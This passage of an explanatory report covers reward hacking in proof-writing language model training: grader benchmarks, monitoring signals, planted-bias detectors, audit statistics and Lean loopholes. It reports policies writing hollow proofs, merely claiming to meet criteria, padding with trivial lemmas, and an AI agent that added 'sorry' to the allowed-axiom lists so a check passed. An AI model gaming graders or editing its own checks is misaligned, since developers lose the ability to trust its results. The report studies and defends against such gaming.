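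In the most efficient version, the grader checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. It stops as soon as it finds an error, so bad proofs often need only one or two checks. With three levels, a proof needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

Huang and colleagues tested this version on 300 olympiad proofs, using GPT-5-mini. Checking reduced the share of wrong proofs accepted from about 32% (calculated from their other results) to 16%. It also reduced the share of correct proofs accepted from 92% to 86%.

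The researchers also reviewed 70 proofs that pessimistic checking had rejected but that were labeled correct in the dataset. With Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, eight of ten rejections were based on a critical error that the original markers had missed. With the smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 were baseless. Pessimistic checking therefore needs a grader that rarely reports errors that aren't there. Because the review concentrated on rejected proofs, it could show that some labels were too generous but not whether others were too harsh.

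### AdvancedMathBench

*AdvancedMathBench*, released in July 2026, builds on this method. Its ProverBench section tests proof-writing with 245 problems, 200 at undergraduate level and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Its VerifierBench section tests graders with 888 model-written proofs. Experts marked each proof from beginning to end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction could fix.

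GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting wrote the best proofs, scoring 64.5 on the undergraduate problems and 48.9 on the doctoral ones. As a grader, the same model accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones.

ProverBench is scored by a grader trained from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, on about 2,000 expert annotations. Most of these described flawed proofs, so the training data also included about 1,200 correct proofs, which models produced by repairing the flaws and other models checked. During training, a meta-verifier compared the grader's analysis with the expert's. The finished system checks each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes all eight checks.

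The table shows how the results changed on 94 proofs that the researchers had kept out of training. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so a grader can't get a high value by accepting or rejecting almost everything.

| Version | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained on the verdict alone | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
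| Trained on the analysis as well | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With extra expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With unanimous acceptance | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Requiring all graders to agree raised the F1 by 3.0 points, compared with 12.7 for the repaired proofs, and reduced the share of invalid proofs that passed from 23% to 15%. The test set is small, so a single verdict changes either rate by at least one percentage point.

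These figures also suggest that the eight checks were far from independent. If each check independently accepted a valid proof with probability 81.4%, all eight would accept only 0.814⁸ = 19% of valid proofs, but they accepted 79.4%. The same calculation predicts that almost no invalid proof would pass, yet 15% did. The grader evidently tends to repeat its verdict on a given proof, so requiring all eight checks to agree rejects fewer valid proofs, but also fewer invalid ones, than it would if the checks were independent.

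The paper's error taxonomy, which shows which flaws graders miss, has four main categories: strategy errors (such as misreading the problem), assumption errors (such as an unsupported premise), reasoning errors (including unjustified leaps and circular arguments), and structural errors (such as an unfinished proof).

Strategy errors were the most common type in GPT-5.5's own failed proofs (44%), while reasoning errors were the most common in the Intern model's (46%). But the two models missed similar flaws when grading. Reasoning and structural errors together accounted for 88% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted and 84% of those that the Intern model accepted.

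A hollow proof contains an error of this kind, so two very different graders may both miss it. But the paper doesn't report how common each kind of error was in the test set, so graders may miss more reasoning errors only because there are more of them.

GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for reasons the researchers considered too strict, such as a conventional omission. If a model like this were one of three graders, its strict grading would often determine the reward.

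*AdvancedMathBench* and the work by Huang and colleagues both tested pessimistic checking on existing proofs and did not use it as a training reward, so they can't show whether a policy trained against it would learn to get past it.

### What M3's results show

Of these tests, only M3's involved training a policy against a pessimistic reward. But Chen and colleagues do not compare versions of the reward with individual layers removed, or repeat the M2 check for false positives during M3's training.

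They point instead to M3's scores of 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 36 out of 42 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. These scores depend heavily on a search procedure called MaxProof, without which M3 scored 27 and 26. In MaxProof, the model writes 32 proofs for a problem, grades each four times and keeps the lowest grade. It then repairs or rewrites the most promising proofs for up to ten rounds and chooses a final answer by comparing the best candidates in pairs.

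Even the scores without search do not isolate the reward's effect, because M3 also had different training data from M2 and additional training in finding and repairing errors. No published result shows how the same model performs when trained with a single grader.

Chen and colleagues say that experts who reviewed the chosen solutions agreed with the reported scores, and that all nine solutions with full marks were complete and correct. They do not name the experts or describe any official marking. They take the review as confirmation that the reward produced few false positives, as intended, but the review covered only proofs that the search selected. M3 graded the proofs during that search, so the review did not directly test the three outside graders that supplied the training reward.

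Two results suggest that the M2 habits had not disappeared. On the first problem of the 2025 olympiad, M3 still wrote a "hand-waved induction step" after training, but reached full marks after its own checks led the search to expand that step. On the second USA problem, the final comparison ranked a 2-point proof above a 6-point one, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a preference for the weaker proof's style.

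The experts also noticed that M3 used exhaustive case analysis for three comparatively routine problems. Its proofs were correct but long, and they missed the main structure of the problems. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favors the argument least likely to draw an objection from any grader. That is plausible, but they do not compare these proofs with ones from a model trained under a less pessimistic reward.

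### The costs of a stricter reward

Chen and colleagues say grading noticeably slows training. Each proof takes seconds to tens of seconds to grade, and most need four calls, one to the rewriting model and three to graders. A batch of 1,024 proofs, the size used for QED-Nano, would need up to 4,096 calls. MiniMax used outside models for the rewriting and grading and gives no total cost. It later trained its own Verifier Expert to imitate the graders, partly because they were too slow for the search.

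Huang and colleagues report that, on a similar task, one check with GPT-5-mini cost 0.6 cents per proof and twelve checks cost 7.1 cents. The version that splits the proof cost 1.4 cents and performed almost as well as twelve checks. MiniMax could save money by calling the graders one after another and stopping at the first score of zero, but each proof that passed would then take longer to grade.

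Taking the minimum score makes valid but unusual proofs more likely to lose credit. If each of the two graders with a marking scheme has a 30% chance of rejecting the Gaussian-integer proof of the two-squares theorem for not using the expected steps, the chance that at least one rejects it is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, assuming independence. The third grader may recognise that the proof is valid, but its high score can't raise the minimum. Over time, this could train the policy to avoid valid methods that aren't in the schemes.

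The rewriting layer creates another risk because all three graders read the same rewritten text. A capable model asked to tidy a proof with gaps might replace "it can be shown" with the missing derivation. All three graders would then correctly approve an argument that the policy never wrote, and taking the lowest of their scores would not help. Chen and colleagues warn of a similar problem in the search, where a grader may "ghostwrite" an incomplete proof into a perfect one. They told the grader to separate what the proof contains from what the grader has inferred, and report that this brought some of the largest gains.

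Rewriting can also damage a good proof. In a problem that asks for all functions satisfying an equation, a complete solution must check that the functions it finds work. The policy might put that check under the heading "Verification", a section that the rewriting model removes. All three graders could then deduct points for a step that the policy had included. Giving one grader the original text would guard against undeserved credit for a repaired proof, since that grader's low score would set the reward, but it would not help a damaged proof, because the other two graders would still score it too low.

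## How can developers tell that scores have stopped tracking proof quality?

The basic test is to sample the policy's proofs at regular points in training, score them again with an independent grader, and plot that grader's average score alongside the training grader's. The proofs are probably improving if both averages rise, but if only the training grader's average rises, the policy has probably learned something that only that grader rewards.

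The independent grader does not have to be as strict as the training grader, because the warning sign is a growing gap between their scores. Suppose the average training score rises from 3 to 4 to 5. If the independent grader gives 2, 3 and 4, it is a point harsher throughout, but its scores rise by the same amount. If it gives 2, 2.5 and 2, the gap has grown from one point to three.

The second opinion must add information that the training scores lack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for pass/fail grading. Suppose the training grader accepts two proofs, one right and one wrong. Its records would be the same if the right and wrong proofs were swapped. A monitor that learns only from those records, however elaborate its analysis, makes the same prediction in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

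A small sample can also make the gap appear to grow by chance. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2 points from proof to proof, the average gap has a standard error of 0.2 points for 100 proofs and 0.06 for 1,000. Regrading 1,000 proofs, about one QED-Nano batch, every 25 training steps would add about 4% to the number of grading calls.

### A grader that did well on tests and failed in training

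Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this method in *From Accuracy to Robustness* on mathematical problems with short answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward from a program that compared each answer with the reference answer. When the program rejected an answer, a small language model checked it again, because a program can miss equivalent answers such as "180 minutes" and "3 hours".

The second opinion came from a general model with 1.5 billion parameters in one run, and from a version that the researchers had fine-tuned to check answers in another. The fine-tuned version did better on a fixed set of answers that the program had not accepted. Of the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, compared with 68% for the general model, and it accepted 62% of the correct answers, compared with 49%.

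At each training checkpoint, Huang and colleagues sampled answers to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o score them. With the fine-tuned grader, the training reward diverged from GPT-4o's score after about 450 iterations, and GPT-4o's score later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long, meaningless text. In the runs that used the general model or the program alone, the two scores stayed close.

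Models rarely give such answers before they train against a grader, which may be why the fixed test set did not reveal the weakness. The researchers then attacked the graders directly with 13 kinds of bad answer to 471 problems. Empty symbols fooled the fine-tuned grader 29.5% of the time and the general grader 23.6% of the time. The researchers suggest that the policy was not strong enough to find the general grader's weaknesses during training. So even if the scores stay together during a run, the grader may not be safe with a stronger policy.

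Regrading is less reliable for proofs than for final answers. GPT-4o only had to decide whether an answer matched the reference answer, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators on 1,000 examples. Graders make many more mistakes on proofs, and different graders often make the same ones. If both graders accept the same kind of hollow proof, both score curves will rise.

Developers could also attack a proof grader directly by taking correct proofs, replacing the critical step with an unproved assertion, and counting how often the grader still gives full marks. This would estimate q, the probability that a bluff succeeds. Because a policy's style changes during training, they would need to rewrite the test proofs in its current style and repeat the test.

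### MiniMax's nine signals

During the M2 run, the policy's proofs became longer and more uniform, and its grader overrated more of them. After the run, MiniMax built a dashboard that tracks nine signals. Chen and colleagues name the signals but do not explain how to read each one, so the interpretations in this table are partly inferred.

| Signal | How gaming could cause it | Innocent explanation |
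|---|---|---|
| Gap between training and evaluation scores | The policy has learned habits that only the training grader rewards | The evaluation problems are harder, or the policy has memorised training problems |
| Scores that cluster at two values | Proofs with a rewarded habit score high and the rest score low | Attempts at hard problems often either succeed or fail completely |
| Longer proofs or hidden reasoning | Longer text contains more keywords and hides gaps | The policy now writes out steps it used to skip |
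| Different scores on proof and non-proof problems | Proof scores rise without any gain on problems with checkable answers | The training helps more with proofs |
| More uniform structure | The grader prefers certain headings | A standard layout makes proofs clearer |
| More uniform openings | The grader prefers certain phrases | The policy has settled on a harmless habit |
| Change in how often the hidden reasoning says "Wait" and corrects itself | The policy has stopped checking its work | The policy makes fewer mistakes |
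| More phrases such as "it can be shown" | The policy asserts hard steps without proof | The phrases refer to routine steps or standard results |
| Combined hacking score | Several warning signs appear together | Better, longer proofs affect several signals at once |

Length is an especially ambiguous sign. In *OPD Before RL*, trained models wrote longer answers to science questions than GPT-5 did, but the extra text the researchers inspected included derivations, stated assumptions and checks of units. Phrases that stand in for an argument are a more direct sign of a weak proof, though developers should count them relative to length, because longer proofs contain more of almost any phrase.

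Chen and colleagues give no alarm thresholds and do not report how often the dashboard would flag a healthy run. They also recommend tracking disagreement between graders, which would take little extra work in a system like M3's that already collects three scores for each proof.

Software can calculate most of these signals for every proof. They may be most useful for deciding when to pay for regrading, since none of them alone shows that a proof is wrong.

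### Regrading with quoted evidence

When no better grader is available, developers can give the training grader stricter instructions. *OPD Before RL* tests this on RubricHub Science, a set of scientific and technical questions. A small Qwen2.5 model first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that had seen the marking criteria, then trained by reinforcement learning on scores from another model, Qwen3-32B.

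The policy increasingly claimed to have met the criteria without doing so. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, it wrote that "the final Boltzmann distribution is derived" and that its response met the criteria, but it did not give the derivation. The grader gave this answer full marks, but gave only 0.648 out of 1 to another model's answer that contained explicit formulas.

The researchers searched 4,096 answers from step 600 for such claims and flagged 3,082 of them. Qwen3-32B then regraded the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. The other answers kept their original scores.

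| Stage | Mean score for all 4,096 answers |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.8297 |
| Stricter regrading | 0.4224 |
| After checks on the quotations | 0.4040 |

The last stage removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or only asked for an answer. The new instructions had already caused most of the fall. Because only the flagged answers changed, their average score must have fallen by about 0.54 in the stricter regrading.

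These figures are for the comparison model. The researchers' proposed method trained a model on a teacher's word-by-word predictions before reinforcement learning, and the same procedure lowered that model's score only from 0.894 to 0.889. So the stricter instructions did not lower scores indiscriminately, although the search flagged only 1.7% of this model's answers for regrading.

The search for claims would have missed other tricks. In a separate run, the policy wrote outlines that told the reader what to discuss or provide, and the grader gave credit as if the policy had supplied the content. The researchers needed a new rule that flagged answers with at least five bullet points beginning with such instructions. By step 896 it flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. They note that the rule can also flag legitimate advice.

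A hollow proof might survive this kind of regrading. A grader asked for evidence of the pigeonhole step in the two-squares theorem could quote a real, relevant sentence that asserts the step without arguing for it. The instructions would need to ask for the lines that carry out the argument, and the grader would still have to judge whether those lines prove the step.

### Testing detectors on planted biases

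In most training runs, nobody knows exactly when the policy began to exploit the grader, so it is hard to test whether a monitor noticed in time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a training set-up that avoids this problem by adding a known bias to the reward:

R = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

A language model gave the clean score. Another judge set the bonus to 1 if the answer had a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a warm tone, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature, once on instruction-following tasks and once on medical questions, for a total of eight runs.

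Six of the runs led to reward hacking. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the average gap between the full reward and the clean score passed a threshold and enough of the highest-scoring answers contained the planted feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the most common result. The starting points ranged from step 68 for a warm tone in medical answers to step 478 for self-praise in instruction-following. Even when the bias is known, the start of hacking can be hard to date. One run changed so gradually that the 12 combinations gave results ranging from step 301 to step 443.

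The policy tended to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature was common in good answers early in training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the policy took more than 400 steps to exploit it. If the same holds for proofs, a policy might quickly learn to name a theorem without applying it, because correct proofs name theorems too.

A second evaluation can miss the damage. After training with the self-praise bias, the instruction-following model's score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following, fell from 31.7 to 23.7, whereas training without a planted bias raised it to 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares chat answers, the biased model scored 10.5, slightly above its 10.3 before training. The researchers suspect that the judging model had a similar bias.

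Detectors tested on the logs of the six hacked runs could read the questions, answers and overall scores, but not the clean score or the bonus. A simple monitor read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and missed the hacking in three runs. Giving it the scores did not reduce the number of misses. An agent that could choose which steps to read and run its own calculations detected all six, and the better of its two versions gave dates that were on average 20 steps from the reference date.

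The agent worked with complete logs, so it could compare early answers with ones from the end of training. Developers watching a run in progress don't have the later answers. The test also left out the two runs without hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

The agent's more successful searches suggest a procedure for human auditors. After finding a suspicious habit, an auditor can measure how common it is at widely spaced steps, find where it increases, and read more answers around that point. In an early trial, one version of the agent mainly compared the beginning and end of a run. It found the hacking but dated it to step 631 instead of step 116.

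The planted features were mostly visible on the surface. A missing mathematical argument is harder to detect, and the researchers caution that subtler hacking may require stronger evaluators or human reviewers.

### How many proofs an expert needs to check

Suppose an expert checks 30 randomly chosen proofs that received high training scores and finds 10 of them wrong, the same numbers as in MiniMax's audit of the M2 run. The estimated error rate is 33%, but with only 30 proofs the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson formula, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

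(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 10/30, n = 30 and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.352 ± 0.160, or about 19% to 51%. The audit shows that the grader has a serious problem, but the sample is too small to tell whether it overrates a fifth of these proofs or half of them.

For larger samples, the number of proofs needed for a margin of m on either side is roughly

n = z²p(1 − p) / m²

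If about a third of the proofs are wrong, estimating that share with a margin of error of ten percentage points takes about 85 proofs. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many, about 340.

Showing that the error rate has changed takes even more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 33%, an expert would need to check about 170 proofs from each of the two stages. A small audit that finds no errors is also weak evidence of safety. If 5% of high-scoring proofs were wrong, a sample of 30 would contain none 21% of the time.

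These calculations assume that the proofs are independent. Sixteen proofs of one problem may all contain the same mistake, so sampling one proof from each of many problems is better. The expert should not know the training score or when the policy wrote the proof, because either could influence the verdict. In the CHERRL study, five of the researchers labelled 120 answers under similar conditions, and all agreed on 85.

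### Why auditors also need to check low-scoring proofs

An audit of high-scoring proofs can find false positives but not false negatives, because a correct proof with a low score is never in the sample. If a grader has begun to reject valid proofs that use unusual methods, this audit could still find no errors.

The audit can't measure the false-positive rate either, if that means the share of all wrong proofs that the grader accepts. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 proofs, of which 200 score high and 800 score low. An expert samples 30 from each group and finds 10 wrong proofs in the high-scoring sample and one correct proof in the low-scoring sample. Scaling these results up to all 1,000 proofs gives the following estimates.

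| | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 67 | 133 |
| Low score | 773 | 27 |

A third of the high-scoring proofs are wrong, but the grader accepted only 67 of the 840 wrong proofs, or 8%. It also rejected 27 of the 160 correct ones, or 17%. This rejection rate is very uncertain because it is based on finding one correct proof among 30 low-scoring ones. The 95% interval for the share of low-scoring proofs that are correct runs from about 0.6% to 17%, so the 800 low-scoring proofs could include from 5 to 133 correct ones.

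*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit of programs that accepted or rejected a model's proposed counterexamples to mathematical statements. One of the researchers judged 101 accepted and 76 rejected outputs and found that the programs had made two mistakes in each group. Two mistakes in 101 are compatible with an error rate between about 0.5% and 7%, and the range for the smaller group is wider.

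### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

A monitor can stop giving useful warnings if developers make it part of the reward. Suppose a developer deducts a point whenever a proof contains "it can be shown". The policy can avoid the deduction by proving the step, but it can also write "a routine calculation gives" or state the result without any introduction. If it only changes the wording, the phrase count falls but the number of missing arguments stays the same.

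A rise in an independent grader's score also stops being independent evidence of improvement once that score becomes part of the reward, because training then favours proofs that the grader overrates. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, similarly concludes that "any single learned check is attackable".

Adding a monitor to the reward can still be worthwhile if it closes a serious loophole, but the developer then needs a different grader, or experts, to check the result.

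A grader's scores can become less reliable even if they never contribute to the reward. If a developer saves 20 versions of the policy and keeps the one that the grader scores highest, the choice will favour a version whose proofs the grader happens to overrate. Choosing among 20 versions applies much less pressure than thousands of training updates, but the winning score will still tend to be too high. Experts who took no part in the choice can give a fairer estimate by marking new proofs from the chosen version.

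## Would checking proofs in a formal language remove the problem?

Formal checking removes the most direct kind of gaming, because a step asserted without proof earns no credit. But developers still have to write formal statements that match the problem and decide which intermediate results deserve partial credit. If the policy writes in ordinary language, another model has to translate its proof, and that model may fill a gap the policy left.

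### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it. In Lean, both the theorem and the proof are code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. The two-squares theorem can look like this:

```
theorem two_squares (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p % 4 = 1) :
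    ∃ a b : ℕ, a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 = p := by
  sorry
```

The first line introduces a whole number p and assumes that it is prime and leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The second line states the conclusion. The word `sorry` stands in for the missing proof, so people can leave gaps while they work. Lean normally gives a warning but still lets later proofs use the theorem.

The command `#print axioms two_squares` exposes the gap by listing every axiom the theorem depends on. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a finished proof should use only three standard axioms. A placeholder adds another, `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. The list includes axioms used by the proof's lemmas, so moving the pigeonhole step into a lemma and leaving `sorry` there would not hide the gap. If the policy declared the step as a new axiom, that axiom would also appear.

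The list does not include assumptions written into the theorem itself. A policy that could edit the theorem might add the pigeonhole result as an assumption and then easily prove the rest. For proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-generated ones, The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator. The developer keeps the theorem in a separate file, and comparator confirms that the submission proves exactly that theorem.

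The policy must also have no access to the check. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026) describes a project in which an automatic check failed because a lemma still contained `sorry`. An AI agent working on the repair added `sorry` to the lists of permitted axioms to make the check pass. An audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and the project restored the lists and proved the lemma.

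### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean's kernel checks a proof against the formal statement but doesn't check whether that statement matches the problem. Suppose a developer turns the critical step of the two-squares proof into a formal checkpoint worth four points: there are whole numbers a and b such that a² + b² is divisible by p and less than 2p. This version leaves out the condition that a² + b² is positive. The policy can earn the four points with a one-line proof using a = b = 0, which Lean would correctly accept.

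A statement can also be vacuous, meaning its assumptions cannot all be true at once. If the developer typed `p % 4 = 0` by mistake, the theorem would be about primes divisible by 4, which do not exist. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the policy could prove the theorem without any argument about squares. The axiom list would not reveal this. In a discussion in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2022), Lean lists no axioms for a lemma that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes that 3 = 4.

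Published test sets contain many such mistakes. *Ground False* examined 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems, and found that 104 were false and another 100 did not faithfully express the original problem, or 56% in total. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on five test sets and their variants. It found 398 defects that a program could confirm, such as statements with counterexamples or contradictory assumptions, though some may be copies of the same defect in different variants. Lean's conventions cause other errors. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in ℕ, Lean's type for non-negative whole numbers.

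A false statement mostly wastes training time, because no proof exists and every attempt scores 0. A statement that is vacuous or too easy does more harm, because training reinforces attempts that exploit the mistake, which score higher than failed attempts at a real proof.

Some mistakes are easy to detect mechanically. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless one and runs the same proof again. If Lean still accepts it, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. The researchers added this test after a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals passed a faithfulness check despite its contradictory assumptions.

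*KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking proofs in statistics papers, reports which assumptions each proof uses. Such a report would give a useful clue in the a = b = 0 example, since that proof never uses the remainder when p is divided by 4.

Neither test can confirm that a statement has the intended meaning. *M2F* (2026) had a human expert compare each target theorem in its formal versions of textbooks with the source, because models that review the statements may make the same errors as the model that wrote them. The expert found nothing to correct. This is a much better result than ProofNet's, but it comes from the project's own audit.

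### ProofGate's audit of three provers

*ProofGate*, a paper by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, combines four checks into one score. The first inspects the axioms each proof relies on, and the second searches for banned proof commands. The third looks for evidence that the formal statement is false, and the fourth estimates how well the statement matches the original problem.

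The checks were applied to proofs released for three language-model provers. The axiom inspection covered 635 proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B for miniF2F, a set of competition-style problems. None contained placeholders or added axioms, apart from axioms that assume Lean's compiler is correct. All 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs passed even without that exception.

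The other eleven used `native_decide`, a command that runs a compiled program and accepts its answer. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that compiler bugs have made it possible to prove false statements this way. These proofs may well be correct, but they depend on much more software than the kernel.

The files released as miniF2F proofs for the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, contained only the problem statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof. This is a fault in the release, and little can be inferred from it about the prover. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) generated new proofs with the eight-billion-parameter version and found no hidden placeholders among the ones Lean accepted.

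The results were worse for whether the statements matched the problems. Automatic text-similarity scoring flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items in the miniF2F test set as mismatched. Experts in another project found a rate within 1.2 percentage points of this, but the two methods may have flagged different statements.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also report three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on a bug in older versions of Lean. The `apply?` command could appear to succeed without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. Two of the proofs were for PutnamBench, a different test set, but the third was for miniF2F, which is hard to reconcile with ProofGate's perfect result. That proof may not have been in the release, or the axiom inspection may have missed the problem.

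Some argue that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises the reward. Three proofs are too few to establish this, and they don't show whether training made provers more likely to exploit the bug in Lean. Lean's developers have fixed that bug, but a training run can produce millions of proofs, so even a rare bug could affect the reward.

### How could a policy earn partial credit in Lean?

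Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. If all 16 attempts at a hard theorem fail, the policy learns nothing, just as with pass/fail grading by a language model. Partial credit has to come from smaller statements that the policy can prove, such as lemmas or subgoals.

The safest approach is for the developer to fix those statements in advance. In the two-squares example, the policy could earn 2 points for proving that x exists and 4 for the full pigeonhole step, including the condition that a² + b² is positive. A hollow proof would get 2 points, the same as the honest partial proof, so bluffing would gain nothing unless the checker had a bug.

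This also solves part of the problem with unusual methods. If any accepted proof of the final theorem earns 7 points, a complete proof with Gaussian integers gets full marks even though it never proves the pigeonhole checkpoint. An unfinished version would still get only the 2 points for x.

Writing a fixed set of lemmas takes work, so a developer might let the policy choose its own and give it one point for each lemma it proves. The policy could then earn points by proving trivial facts such as n + 0 = n. Suppose three attempts each prove two useful lemmas and a fourth proves three trivial ones. The scores are 2, 2, 2 and 3, so the fourth attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 even though it made no progress towards the theorem.

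Requiring that the lemmas together imply the theorem would not prevent this. The policy could restate the theorem as one lemma, leave it unproved, and add nine trivial lemmas with proofs. Lean would confirm that the ten lemmas imply the theorem and that nine of them are proved. Like a hollow proof, this attempt would leave out all the difficult work, yet it would score 0.9 if the reward were the share of lemmas proved.

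Giving credit only for lemmas used in a finished proof would exclude most of this padding, but it would also give no credit to unfinished proofs, which are the reason for partial credit. Another option is to give less credit for lemmas that a weak prover can already prove. Trivial lemmas would then get almost no credit, but a difficult lemma irrelevant to the theorem would still get a lot of credit.

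In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, rewards for individual proof commands worked best alongside a reward for the finished proof. This may be partly because Lean can accept a command that brings the proof no closer to completion. The experiment did not test rewards for lemmas.

### Translating ordinary proofs into Lean

A developer who wants readable proofs could let the policy write ordinary mathematics and have another model translate each proof into Lean. If the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the translation, a wrong proof can still earn full marks.

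Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example. They took the true statement that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and wrote a false proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, this product is −1, while p(0) is 1. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to turn the argument into Lean code that compiles. It found the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and returned a valid proof. Lean verified the theorem, even though the original argument was wrong.

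A translator could repair the hollow two-squares proof in the same way by supplying the pigeonhole argument. It might not need that argument, because it could cite the theorem from Lean's main mathematical library.

Let t be the probability that the translator can prove a theorem without help from the policy's text. If nobody compares the translation with that text, a proof with no real argument passes with probability of at least about t. A more capable translator therefore makes bluffing more likely to succeed. Developers could estimate t by giving the translator the theorem with a blank proof and counting how often it succeeds.

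The remedy is to check that the Lean code follows the original argument, which is much harder than checking that it compiles. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case. But this result covers all possible texts, so we can't use it to estimate how often a translator would fail on ordinary olympiad proofs.

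Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' audits of *LeanPRM* suggest that the errors in Lean's labels for individual steps are mostly rejections of correct steps, which a policy can't exploit. However, the model that wrote the proofs had not been trained with a reward for getting them past the translation check, so undeserved acceptances could become more common in training.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested whether models distort a problem to make its proof work, by having GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean and prove the results. Between 87% and 99% of the code compiled, and the paper found no evidence of systematic distortion when a model wrote the formal statement and the proof together. This is reassuring about those two models, but they were not being trained on a reward for code that compiles.

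### How far formal checking reached in late 2026

Formal provers can already solve many competition problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 438 released proofs cover about 90% of the 488 problems in miniF2F, although many of those problems are easier than the ones at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some formal statements may also differ from the original problems.

Formal proofs now also accompany some research results. In August 2026, OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs contained no `sorry` placeholders and took this to mean that every step was fully verified. This is good evidence, but a reader would also need to check for added axioms and compare the formal theorems with the published claims.

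OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows why it matters to compare the Lean proof with the written one. Bastounis and colleagues found places where the two differ. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and so proves less. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in Lean. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

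On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contains 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae reports in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could contain errors.

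A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error is an ordinary mistake, not evidence that the model had learned to exploit a grader, but a faithful Lean version of the argument would have failed where the error occurred.

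Formal proofs were less common in some fields than the overall figure suggests. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts related to his work in number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had been formally verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).
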